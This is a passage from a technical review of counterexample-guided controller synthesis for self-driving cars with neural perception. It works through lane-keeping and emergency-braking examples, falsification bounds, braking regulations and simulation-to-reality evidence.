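A smaller |p2| is not always safer either. With p2 = 0, the controller would not use the car's position and would only steer the car parallel to the road. If p1 stays at −3.93 in the linear model, a car at 15 km/h can meet the four-second deadline from the difficult start only if |p2| is at least about 0.16, even with perfect perception. Overshoot returns when |p2| exceeds about 1.4. The chosen value of 0.63 and the original 0.8 both lie well inside this range.

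### Heading errors, steering limits and curves

The final controller relies heavily on θ_Δ, which comes from a compass, a detailed map and a GPS that Ghosh and colleagues call imprecise. A constant error in θ_Δ shifts the car sideways by |p1|/|p2| times that error. An error of 0.05 rad (about 3°) shifts the car 3 cm with the first gains but 31 cm with the final ones, which is enough to keep it out of the target region. The larger ratio protects the car against errors in d̂ but makes it ten times as sensitive to errors in heading. Because the surrogate contained no heading errors, synthesis did not penalize a larger |p1| for this sensitivity. If the simulated heading was accurate, as the experiment assumes, the falsifier could not have revealed the weakness either.

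Large gains also require large steering angles and a fast steering response. At the difficult start, the final controller commands 1.23 rad, or 71°, while the first controller would command only 25°. Lee limits the front wheels to 30° and Ghosh's earlier experiment to 45°. With the 30° limit and perfect perception, the largest deviation in the linear model rises from 0.50 to about 0.57 m, still well below 1 m, so the limit alone is not a serious problem. Delay may be a bigger one. At 25 km/h the final controller corrects most of a heading error within about a tenth of a second, and if the steering mechanism takes as long to respond, the heading starts to overshoot again. The linear model includes none of these effects, though the simulator's physics may include some.

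Both the experiment and the model leave out curves. To follow a steady curve, the car has to keep its wheels turned, but this controller turns them only in response to a deviation or a heading difference. Applied to a curve of radius r, the linear model gives an offset of L/(|p2|·r). With the final gains, the offset is about 4 cm at a radius of 100 m and 22 cm at 20 m, before any perception error. The first gains give a slightly smaller offset of 18 cm on the tighter curve.

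Lee removes this offset with a controller that treats curvature as an unknown disturbance. A filter estimates the disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured motion, and the controller adds the steering needed to cancel it. In simulations at 72 km/h, the largest offset was between 2.2 and 2.4 cm, depending on the solver. Lee's car gets its lateral position from a camera, as Ghosh and colleagues' car does, but it also gets its heading from the camera. The filter's model includes zero-mean random measurement noise but no constant camera error, so a constant bias in the lateral estimate would still shift the car by the same amount.

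*Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) accounts for perception error when planning the car's path. A controller that treated the estimated road edges as exact used the full width between them and sometimes approached or crossed the real ones. The controller that allowed for error stayed nearer the estimated centre line. In tests with uncertainty settings of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm, each with ten starting positions, the worst-case deviation was smallest at 10 cm, the calibrated value. It was larger at 20 cm, which is a practical reason to fit error sets closely to the perception module's real behaviour.

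## Automatic braking worked through

In automatic braking, overestimating and underestimating the distance to an obstacle lead to different accidents, whereas in lane keeping an estimate 0.3 m too far to the left does about as much harm as one 0.3 m too far to the right. If the perception module misses an obstacle or places it too far away, the car brakes late and may hit it. If the module reports an obstacle that does not exist or places a real one too close, the car brakes unexpectedly and the driver behind may run into it. Making the controller brake more readily reduces the first risk but increases the second, so a designer has to weigh both.

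### How regulators test for both errors

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, covers both errors. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires a car to stop by itself behind a stationary car, without touching it, at any test speed from 10 to 80 km/h. Other tests use slower cars, braking cars or pedestrian dummies, and some of the pedestrian tests are run in the dark.

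Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking, so a car that brakes gently for no reason still passes.

Most manufacturers have to comply from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed moving that date to September 2031. In its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA reports that in preliminary tests cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on the second kind of error, false-positive braking, and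 on the risks of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). The dispute is about how well automatic emergency braking systems must work. Twenty manufacturers already fit them to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary commitment (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

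Many other countries use *UN Regulation No. 152*, which entered into force in January 2020 and applies to cars and vans. It sets requirements for braking systems without obliging manufacturers to fit them. It also includes a warning that false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off. False alarms can therefore do further harm, because a system that is switched off misses every obstacle.

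Regulators have revised the UN rule several times. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a list of amendments on a website that tracks vehicle rules, includes changes from September 2021 that improved the assessment of false reactions. In January 2026 the responsible UN working party agreed to set up a new group on emergency braking to recommend further revisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*. At the same session, Canada's representative described tests outside the official protocols in which performance depended on the colour of pedestrians' clothes. Blue trousers and black shirts gave the best results, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

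Colour also mattered in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, but the US false-activation tests would probably not have exposed the problem. They measure braking when nothing blocks the way, and the car in the experiment braked too early for real cones. Its hardest possible braking was 2.5 m/s², only just above the 0.25 g limit.

### The controller and its distance estimate

The simulated scenes vary in the colour and orientation of the broken-down car and in the speed of traffic. A second car follows the car under test at the same speed. It has full knowledge of the cones and, as Ghosh and colleagues put it, brakes "in an optimal way". The car under test has to stop without hitting the cones or being hit by the second car.

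While D̂ is greater than p1, the controller brakes at v − p2, which brings the speed down towards p2. Once D̂ is p1 or less, it brakes at v²/(2D̂). Braking is limited to between 0 and 2.5 m/s². (The paper's signs conflict, because it gives the first formula as p2 − v, which is negative for a car going faster than p2, but restricts the control action to values between 0 and 2.5.) A limit of 2.5 m/s² is mild for an emergency system. In the US tests that include braking by the driver, the pedal setting alone has to produce an average deceleration of 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s².

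The law reflects an expert's judgement that the distance estimate is less reliable at long range, as one would expect when it is based on the size of a box in an image. An object's apparent height is inversely proportional to its distance. Suppose a cone is 0.7 m tall and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so that the cone appears about 700/D pixels tall at a distance of D metres. At 16.5 m, the cone is 42 pixels tall, and a box one pixel too tall makes the estimate 0.4 m too short. At 35.2 m, the cone is only 20 pixels tall, and the same mistake makes the estimate 1.7 m too short. For small mistakes, the error grows with the square of the distance.

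Larger errors in the estimated distance require a larger mistake in the bounding box, such as including part of a neighbouring object. A box twice as tall as the cone halves the estimated distance.

Ghosh and colleagues built the distinction between near and far into the control law by hand. The synthesis program only had to find where "near" begins and how fast the car should travel before that point.

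### From 25 m to 16.5 m

The synthesis program first returned p1 = 25 m and p2 = 7.02 m/s, and VerifAI found a few counterexamples for this pair. In these runs, the perception module reported a distance of less than 25 m although the cones were much farther away. The car slowed down quickly, and the car behind crashed into it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The car is travelling at 7.02 m/s, and from 50 m onwards the module reports half the true distance. At 50 m the estimate is 25 m, so the controller starts braking at v²/(2 × 25), or about 1 m/s². With the estimate always at half the distance, the speed falls in proportion to the distance:

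v = 7.02 × D/50

After five seconds, the car is 25 m from the cones and has slowed to 3.5 m/s. A driver who started 10 m behind and kept a steady 7.02 m/s now reaches the car's rear bumper. That driver had no reason to brake for the cones yet, because stopping from 7.02 m/s at 2.5 m/s² takes only 9.9 m.

After Ghosh and colleagues refitted the surrogate and synthesised a new controller, VerifAI again found only a few counterexamples. In all of them, the broken-down car was nearly the same colour as the cones, and the car under test again braked too early. The researchers conclude that the perception module behaves differently when the colours are similar.

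After another refit, the synthesis program returned p1 = 16.5 m and p2 = 7.6 m/s, and the loop ended with this pair. Lowering p1 helps because the controller ignores every estimate above it. If the cones are 50 m away, the estimate must now be at least 33.5 m too short, up from 25 m, to trigger braking at v²/(2D̂). In the invented example, the car would start this braking at 33 m instead of 50 m.

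The final surrogate is based on 40 counterexamples. The paper states that both rounds produced "few" counterexamples but does not report how many of the 40 came from each.

### Cones that the network does not detect

In the final surrogate, the network may fail to detect the cones when they are more than 35.2 m away. The estimate is then infinite, and the car does not slow down until the first detection. The paper does not give the car's initial speed, but the braking limit restricts it. No controller limited to 2.5 m/s² can stop a car within 35.2 m if it is travelling faster than √(2 × 2.5 × 35.2) ≈ 13.3 m/s, or 48 km/h.

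The final controller comes close to this limit. If the network detects the cones at 35.2 m and the estimates are exact from then on, the controller can stop the car from about 13.1 m/s (47 km/h). It first brakes at the full 2.5 m/s², eases off as the speed approaches 7.6 m/s, and reaches 16.5 m at about 9.1 m/s, when full braking is just enough to stop in time. At 80 km/h, the highest speed in the US tests without braking by the driver, the car would need 99 m to stop. The experiment therefore covers fairly slow traffic, unless the network usually detects the cones much earlier.

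The figure of 35.2 m is also only as reliable as the data. A surrogate fitted to counterexamples includes only the missed detections that occurred in those runs, and a miss at 30 m may be possible even though none of the 40 runs included one.

### Margins in front of the car

Suppose the final controller receives exact estimates and the car reaches D = 16.5 m at 7.6 m/s. It brakes at 7.6²/(2 × 16.5) ≈ 1.75 m/s². From then on, v² and D fall in the same proportion, so the braking stays at 1.75 m/s² until the car stops at D = 0. The paper does not specify how the simulator measures D, so it is unclear whether any space is left between the bumper and the cones.

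Now let D̂ always be 2 m too large. The car starts braking when the cones are 14.5 m away and aims for a point 2 m beyond them. At a true distance D its speed is

v = 7.6 × √((D + 2)/16.5)

so it hits the cones at about 2.65 m/s, or 9.5 km/h. No choice of p1 and p2 prevents this collision. A larger p1 or a smaller p2 lowers the impact speed, but the car still aims for a point behind the cones. To remove the error, the designer would have to change the law itself, for example by subtracting 2 m from every estimate.

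Even with the same error, the car stops before the cones if the estimate becomes exact by the time they are 4.7 m away. At that distance, the car is travelling at 4.8 m/s and needs the full 2.5 m/s² of braking to stop in time.

A complete loss of detection is more dangerous. If the network stops detecting the cones just as a car travelling at p2 reaches the distance p1, the controller does not brake and the car continues at p2. With the final parameters, full braking from 7.6 m/s takes 11.6 m, so the network has to detect the cones again within 4.9 m of travel, or about 0.65 seconds.

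The same calculations for the first pair show what the change of parameters cost:

| | p1 = 25, p2 = 7.02 | p1 = 16.5, p2 = 7.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking with exact estimates | 1.0 m/s² | 1.75 m/s² |
| Shortest stopping distance from p2 | 9.9 m | 11.6 m |
| Longest harmless loss of detection from p1 onwards | 2.2 s | 0.65 s |
| Impact speed if D̂ is always 2 m too large | 2.0 m/s | 2.65 m/s |
| Distance by which that error must disappear | 1.3 m | 4.7 m |
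| Distance at which a halved estimate starts the final braking | 50 m | 33 m |

The final controller does worse than the first in every row except the last. It tolerates estimates that are too short better, but tolerates estimates that are too long or missing less well. This trade-off is reasonable if the real network's errors are mostly estimates that are too short. The counterexamples give some evidence that they are, since the failures Ghosh and colleagues describe are all cases of early braking.

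But those runs probably contain little information about errors close to the cones, because the test car may never get near them if the following car hits it well before. The surrogate assumes exact estimates outside the recorded states. It can't have allowed a lasting overestimate right up to the cones, because no controller of this form would then have been safe. Only VerifAI's search in the simulator, which uses the real network at every distance, checked for errors of this kind.

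### The surrogate leaves out the car behind

The simulator specification φ_S requires the car to avoid both collisions. The surrogate contains only D and v, so its specification φ_M cannot refer directly to the car behind. Ghosh and colleagues define φ_M as the projection of φ_S onto D and v, so a pair of values is acceptable if at least one safe simulator state has those values.

A car that has stopped 30 m before the cones is safe if nobody is close behind, so φ_M allows the pair D = 30, v = 0. φ_M also allows this pair when a following car has just crashed into the stopped one, because the surrogate represents both situations identically. A counterexample caused by early braking therefore violates φ_S, but the matching surrogate trace satisfies φ_M.

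This breaks one condition of the earlier argument that a rejected controller should not return, namely that every violation of φ_S also violates φ_M. After the first round, the fitting program could reproduce every short estimate in the counterexamples, and the pair (25, 7.02) could still pass on the new surrogate. Short estimates even make the car safer with respect to the cones. The synthesis program could then propose the same pair again, VerifAI would find the same kind of failure, and the loop could repeat without progress.

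The parameters also changed in a way that the need to avoid the cones cannot explain by itself. Suppose a car has already slowed to p2 before it reaches the distance p1, and the estimation error depends only on D. With a larger p1, the car starts braking no later and is no faster at any later distance. A smaller p2 has a similar effect. So if (16.5, 7.6) keeps such a car off the cones, (25, 7.02) does too. A synthesis program that only had to avoid the cones would not have needed to replace the first pair.

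Something else must have moved the parameters. The expert who supplied φ_M may have added a requirement that stands in for the following car. Ghosh and colleagues do mention that good parameters depend on "the dynamics of the agents", which may include that car. Alternatively, the synthesis program starts from random values and can return any pair that passes, so it may have found a pair that also protected the following car by chance. In that case, the surrogate did not help protect that car, and the loop amounted to guessing parameters and testing each guess in the simulator.

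A designer could close the gap by adding the following car's distance and speed to the surrogate, but that would raise the number of state variables from two to four and make synthesis harder. A simpler option is to add a rule about D and v, such as requiring the car to stay at or above 5 m/s while the cones are more than 25 m away. If the network reports half the true distance, the first controller breaks this rule because it has slowed the car to 3.5 m/s by the 25 m mark. The final controller starts the last phase of braking at 33 m and passes the mark at 5.8 m/s. If p2 is 7.6 m/s and the worst error is a halved distance estimate, the rule allows values of p1 up to 19 m.

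A rule like this would push the synthesis program toward a lower p1. But its numbers are invented, and choosing them properly requires knowing how closely the second car follows and how hard it can brake, neither of which the paper gives.

It also does not explain why p1 ended up at 16.5 m. With exact estimates and a speed of 7.6 m/s, any p1 of at least 11.6 m leaves enough room to stop. The fitted errors may have become much larger just beyond 16.5 m, or the synthesis program may have stopped at the first value that passed. The paper omits the parameters from the second round, which could help to settle this by showing whether p1 fell steadily as the surrogate gained data or jumped from one random solution to another. It also does not report how the controller would have performed with a p1 of 14 or 19 m.

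## What a run that ends without counterexamples establishes

In both driving cases, the loop ended because VerifAI found no more counterexamples. Four premises connect that result to the claim that the car is safe on the road:

1. If any setting in the search ranges led to a violation, the falsifier would have found one.
2. The search varies every factor that matters for safety.
3. The expert chose an adequate state map, surrogate dynamics, controller form and specification.
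4. The simulator behaves like the road.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The method depends on domain expertise in designing the surrogate, and a lack of counterexamples "does not always guarantee" that the controller meets its specification. In their summary, however, they describe testing the controller with a falsifier "to prove its safety", which a search with a fixed budget cannot do.

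### How much a clean search is worth

A falsifier stops when its budget runs out, even if a violation remains. Testing proves safety only if it covers every case, which requires a finite number of cases (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). In the braking example, trying 100 values each for the broken-down car's colour, its orientation and the speed of traffic would take a million simulations and still leave the values in between untested.

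Random runs support a weaker but exact statement about the probability q that a run fails. If n independent random runs all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that q is at most about 3/n, because the chance of n passes, (1 − q)ⁿ, falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

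After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, because at that rate all 300 runs would pass only 4.9% of the time. A 1% rate would be terrible for a car, since with four-second runs it means one failure every seven minutes of simulated driving. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean runs. The failure rate also depends on how the simulator draws its settings. Orange cars, for example, may be much more or less common in the simulator than on the road.

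The bound does not apply to runs that a search chooses adaptively. Suppose 2% of all settings are unsafe, and that they lie in one corner, with robustness values no lower near the corner than elsewhere. The chance that 300 independent runs all miss the corner is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A guided search that makes 20 random runs and spends the other 280 close to the lowest robustness value it has found will miss the corner whenever the first 20 runs do, which happens 67% of the time. When they miss it, both searches produce the same result, 300 runs without a failure. If robustness did fall gradually towards the corner, the guided search would probably work better, but we can't tell whether it does from the number of runs without a failure.

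In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) see a basic problem with nearly all falsifiers: the "smart sampling" that finds failures quickly also makes a run without counterexamples hard to interpret.

The best argument for the guided search is that it found counterexamples to the first lane-keeping gains, which had passed many random simulations. A run of the same search that finds none is therefore some evidence that a controller is safe. A designer could measure the strength of that evidence by running the falsifier on controllers with known, rare failures and counting how often it finds them within its budget. Ghosh and colleagues report neither such a check nor the size of the budget.

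A designer can also combine the two kinds of search by letting the guided search finish, fixing p, and then making 300 new random runs. The designer must fix p before making these runs. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses a bound of this type and stresses that the choice of candidate must not depend on the samples that evaluate it. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a loop tests up to five controllers in this way and accepts the first that passes, the chance of accepting one with a failure rate above 1% can reach about 23%. To keep that chance at 5%, each controller would need to pass about 460 runs instead of 300.

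*Part-X* describes a search method that estimates how much of the search space is unsafe and where. The method divides the space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness values in each. It classifies a box as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of the lowest value there is above zero, and as unsafe if even an optimistic estimate of the highest value is below zero. It splits the undecided boxes and samples them again. Pedrielli and colleagues note that the method can also assess runs from another falsifier, so it could be applied to the last VerifAI search. However, the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well the Gaussian processes model robustness.

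### What convergence results add

In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues proved two theorems about their version of Bayesian optimisation. Both depend on B, a limit on how sharply each safety margin can vary with the settings. B helps to determine β, which controls how pessimistic the search is.

The first theorem concerns the pessimistic guess at the robustness value. If its lowest value over all settings is above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ no setting leads to a violation. The second theorem gives a number of runs n* that is enough to come within ε of the true minimum, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

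n* / (β·γ) = C/ε²

Here C is a constant that depends on the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the runs could provide about the margins. If the lowest robustness value found after n* runs is greater than ε, the controller is safe for all settings. Since β and γ also grow with the number of runs, halving ε takes more than four times as many runs.

These results show that a search that finds no counterexamples can verify safety probabilistically, but the two driving cases do not meet the required conditions. The loop stops after a fixed number of attempts, and the paper does not say whether that number reached n* or whether the pessimistic guess was above zero everywhere. B is also unknown for a neural network that takes rendered images as input. If the network stops detecting the cones when the car next to them turns a certain shade of orange, the margin may jump, and the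 usual Gaussian process models assume that it has no jumps.

In the 2018 test on the larger of a sine and a cosine curve, kinks broke the smoothness assumption. The true minimum was about −0.06, which counts as a violation, but one search with a single Gaussian process settled on a point with a positive value. A user would have seen the search converge without finding a violation.

Ghosh and colleagues (2021) cite this earlier work for a different claim, that a surrogate fitted to more and more data will eventually reproduce the simulator. The theorems do not support that claim, because they are about finding the lowest robustness value for one fixed controller. An optimiser can find that value while leaving most of the perception module's behaviour unexplored.

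### Settings that nobody varied

Suppose a car with the final braking controller drives towards a low sun on a real road, and glare keeps the network from detecting the cones until they are 10 m away. Even if the car has already slowed to 7.6 m/s, it needs 11.6 m to stop, so it hits the cones at about 2.8 m/s, or 10 km/h. If the simulator keeps the sun in one place, no number of runs will produce this collision. The 3/n bound would still be correct, but it would not cover failures caused by glare.

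The obvious remedy is to add the sun's position to the search. Each new setting makes the space harder to cover, though. With three settings, 300 runs are enough for a grid with between six and seven values of each, but with six settings they allow fewer than three. (The bound for independent random runs does not get worse as settings are added, which is another reason to make some.)

The remedy also requires a renderer that draws glare realistically. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies that test driving systems, reports that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. A simulator good enough for testing route planning may therefore be unsuitable for testing perception.

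A more modest conclusion covers only the conditions included in the search. "Safe on a straight, empty road between 15 and 25 km/h, in the simulated light" is a claim that other engineers can check and criticise. But it is useful only if something prevents the car from relying on the controller in other conditions, and the car may be unable to detect a relevant change in the light.

### Mistakes in the expert's choices

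The method requires substantial expert input, but many mistakes in the surrogate cannot make a bad controller pass. The final test runs the controller in the full simulator with the real perception module, without using the state map α, the dynamics f_M, the fitted error sets or the surrogate specification φ_M. An error in any of these may lead the synthesis program to propose a bad controller, which the falsifier then has a chance to reject. In the braking example, φ_M left out the car behind, but VerifAI still reported the rear-end collisions because φ_S included them.

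Mistakes in the simulator, the search ranges or φ_S are more serious because the last test shares them:

| Mistake | Can the search in the simulator expose it? |
|---|---|
| The surrogate's state leaves out colour | Yes, if the search varies colour |
| The surrogate's dynamics are too simple | Yes, if the resulting controller fails in the simulator |
| The controller form cannot handle the errors | Yes, but the failure does not identify the cause |
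| The fitted error sets are too wide | No; the controller may be needlessly cautious but still pass |
| The simulated compass is exact and the real one is not | No |
| φ_S lets the car leave the target region again after reaching it | No |
| The car behind never follows as closely as real drivers do | No |

A "Yes" in this table still depends on the search finding the failure. For example, a search limited to straight roads cannot reveal that the car runs wide on curves under the lane-keeping law.

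### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether VerifAI's results carry over to a real car. Two of them, Pant and Seshia, also worked on the synthesis method. The team built a digital copy of part of a test facility in Concord, California. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The team counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

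Two percent of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe. They did 23 runs in total across these cases, using a Lincoln sedan, the Apollo 3.5 driving software and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including one collision |
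| Marginally safe | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

The simulator clearly helped to find dangerous cases. On the track, 5 of the 8 runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, compared with 1 of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming independent runs. The 15 runs matter more for the safety argument. Fourteen were safe, but a sample this small is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, although the closest distance in simulation had been 5.85 m.

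To measure the gap between simulation and track more directly, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs and re-simulated each one five times with the settings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in place or time. A difference of 1 m at a single point, or a delay of one second throughout, gives a distance of 1. The distance between the track and simulated paths was 5 to 11, and they concluded that the simulator was "not yet accurate enough" to derive guarantees for the real car.

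The five repeats also differed from one another, by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, even though the simulator was deterministic. The variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. In such a system, a setting that passes once may fail the next time, so a falsifier that runs each setting only once can miss violations even at settings it has tested.

The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and one to perception. The last was the only one that ended in a collision, after Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Because perception caused only one unsafe run, the experiment provides little evidence about whether simulated perception errors match real ones.

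### Perception and the reality gap in 2025

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated perception from the other differences between simulation and reality. They drove a small car around an indoor track with obstacles and repeated the drives in a simulated copy. One driving system was modular, with obstacle detection from a depth sensor, a planner and a controller. The other was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. In a mixed-reality version, the real car drove on real sensor data with simulated objects added.

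| System and course | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any version of the test.

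The modular system on the difficult course is the closest parallel to a loop that ends without counterexamples, because it had no failures in simulation but the real car failed half the time. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the car completed all eight runs in reality and in simulation, and the difference between the real and simulated paths shrank from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The simulator had reproduced the car's motion reasonably well but not the perception errors.

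Eight runs without a failure are weak evidence, since they allow a failure rate of up to 31%, and driving a slow model car in a laboratory is very different from driving on a road. But the mixed-reality runs support the explanation, because they kept the real sensor data and the modular system again hit an obstacle at the same place as in reality.

Such direct comparisons are fairly rare. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. In 107 of them, researchers compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, when real failures do not appear in simulation, from false alarms, when simulated failures do not occur in reality. They also warn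 that building a simulation from real recordings does not by itself show that tests in it would give the same verdict as road tests.

### Simulators built from recorded drives

Many recent simulators reconstruct recorded scenes and draw them from new viewpoints. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. The images look much more like camera footage than those of an ordinary game engine, and several groups have measured how driving systems respond to them.

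*DecoupleGS* (2026) compares how UniAD, a driving model that works from camera images, responds to real and simulated images of the same drives. The average error of its planned path was 0.76 m with real images. With four neural simulators, it ranged from 0.82 m, for the simulator the paper introduces, to 1.15 m. The shortest predicted time to a collision was 3.5 seconds with real images and between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds with simulated ones. All four simulators made the model's driving look more dangerous than real images did, which would tend to produce false alarms. The model's actions did not affect the next image in this test.

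With that feedback, small rendering errors can add up. In an experiment in *RECAST* (2026), the safety results of one fixed planner changed with the method of drawing other road users. When such a run ends in a crash, it is hard to tell whether the planner or the rendering caused it. According to *AETHER* (2026), tests that replay recorded traffic systematically count collisions caused by the simulation as planner failures. *Cam2Sim* (2026) can help investigate such effects because it can run the same steering network in the same reconstructed scene with either ordinary simulator images or Gaussian splatting.

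*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a simulator in which a generative model produces the video. Several driving policies ranked in the same order by incident rate in this simulator as in one reconstructed from recordings, and the paper presents this as direct evidence that the generative simulator is a faithful stand-in for the real world. The ranking helps a developer choose among policies, but it is less useful for deciding whether one controller is safe, because a simulator that failed to reproduce half of every policy's failures would give the same ranking. The comparison is also with another simulator and not with real driving, although the researchers had found that simulator to be close to the recordings.

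These comparisons test the simulator on ordinary drives, and close agreement there may not extend to the runs that a falsifier selects. The search tends to pick settings where rendering errors cause a failure, and unsafe runs take the car away from the recorded path, where the simulator has less footage to work from.

False alarms from the simulator take up engineers' time, and they can also make the real car less safe when the loop fits a surrogate to them. If a renderer made the cones look closer than they would on a real road, the synthesis program might lower p1 to prevent early braking. The real car would then have less room to recover from a missed detection.

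### The evidence from the two driving cases

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with two controller parameters. They report one run of the loop per task, and both runs succeeded. The synthesis program starts from random values, so another run could take a different course. They did not test the controllers on a real car or in a second simulator.

The paper also lacks the comparisons that would show which parts of the method matter. It does not compare the method with designing a controller for a single error bound that applies everywhere. Nor does it compare it with fitting the surrogate to the same number of random runs, which would test whether counterexamples are better data. The researchers write that, in their experience, the approach improves safety with far less data than improving the perception module alone, but they give no figures.

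With only two parameters, a designer could do without a surrogate. A grid of ten values for p1 and ten for p2 contains 100 controllers, and a falsifier could test each one directly. At 300 simulations per controller, this would take 30,000 simulations, or fewer if the falsifier stopped at each controller's first failure. The loop tried only a handful of controllers per task, so it may well have needed far fewer simulations, but the paper does not report how many it used. The advantage should be greater for controllers with ten or twenty parameters, where a grid would be too large to test, but the method has not yet been shown to work on them.

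The case studies support the narrower claim that the final controller parameters passed a guided search that earlier parameters had failed, in the same simulator and with the same perception module. That gives an engineer choosing between the two lane-keeping controllers a good reason to prefer the second, at least if the car's heading data is as accurate as in the simulation.

For the braking system, the fitted surrogate also condenses 40 counterexamples into an easily read plot of estimated against true distance, which shows where the estimates were too short and where the network missed the cones. The plot and the colours of the cars in those runs can help engineers decide what to investigate next, but they don't show how often the errors occur.

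An engineer could check these errors on a test track without risking a collision. At the facility in Concord, about eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half day to complete about 25 runs. This pace is far too slow for a search but fast enough to repeat selected cases. A driver could approach real cones next to an orange car and then a blue one, while the perception module records D̂ and a precise positioning system records D. If the estimates were too short only next to the orange car, the errors found in simulation would reflect a real weakness of the network.

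## Perception models with measured or guaranteed coverage

When the counterexample-guided loop ends, nobody knows how often the real module's estimates fall inside the surrogate's sets. The sets contain every estimate from the counterexamples, but the fitting program never checks them against any others. Several groups have built perception models and either measured how much of the module's behaviour the models cover or proved a lower bound on that coverage. Most leave the controller unchanged.

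### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract is a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of estimates that the module may report. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state x in a region X, and in every permitted environment (light and weather, for example), the module's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller could receive any estimate in M(x) at every step, all traces would still meet the safety specification.

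Together, the conditions make the real closed loop safe. As with the earlier guaranteed over-approximation, the model with M can reproduce a real run step by step. X must also contain every state that the specification accepts, because M covers the module only inside X. Correctness then ensures that the specification accepts each new state, which is therefore inside X.

(Li and colleagues instead require X to contain every state that the real system can reach. This looks circular, but a crude overestimate of those states is enough.)

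The 2021 method takes the errors from the data and searches for a controller that tolerates them, whereas contract methods usually fix the controller and work out which errors it tolerates. The reduced lane-keeping problem, in which one correction of p·d̂ must bring the car within 0.3 m of the centre, shows the difference. With errors of up to 0.1 m, every p from 1/3 to 1.4 was safe. If p is instead fixed at 0.5 and the error e varies, the final deviation is (d − e)/2, so the car is safe whenever e lies between d − 0.6 and d + 0.6. The controller therefore tolerates an error of 0.6 m in either direction on the centre line, but an underestimate of only 0.2 m when the car is 0.4 m off centre.

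An engineer can then test the module against these limits. Retraining the module does not invalidate the proof of correctness, so the engineer only needs to repeat the test.

### Sets derived from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues built such sets for a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings in camera images, to keep its lane. The perception module estimates the deviation and the relative orientation. The controller sets the steering angle to the orientation plus an angle that grows with the deviation.

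The researchers took all states up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and up to 15° from the road's direction, and divided them into rectangular cells. For each cell, they did the following:

1. They rendered at least 300 images from random states in the cell, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and ran the perception module on them.
2. They fitted a linear regression from the true values to the estimates. The regression gives the centre of M(x), so the set follows any systematic bias of the module.
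3. They searched all states in the cell for the harmful estimate closest to the centre. The distance to it, less a small allowance for the solver's inaccuracy, is the radius of M(x).

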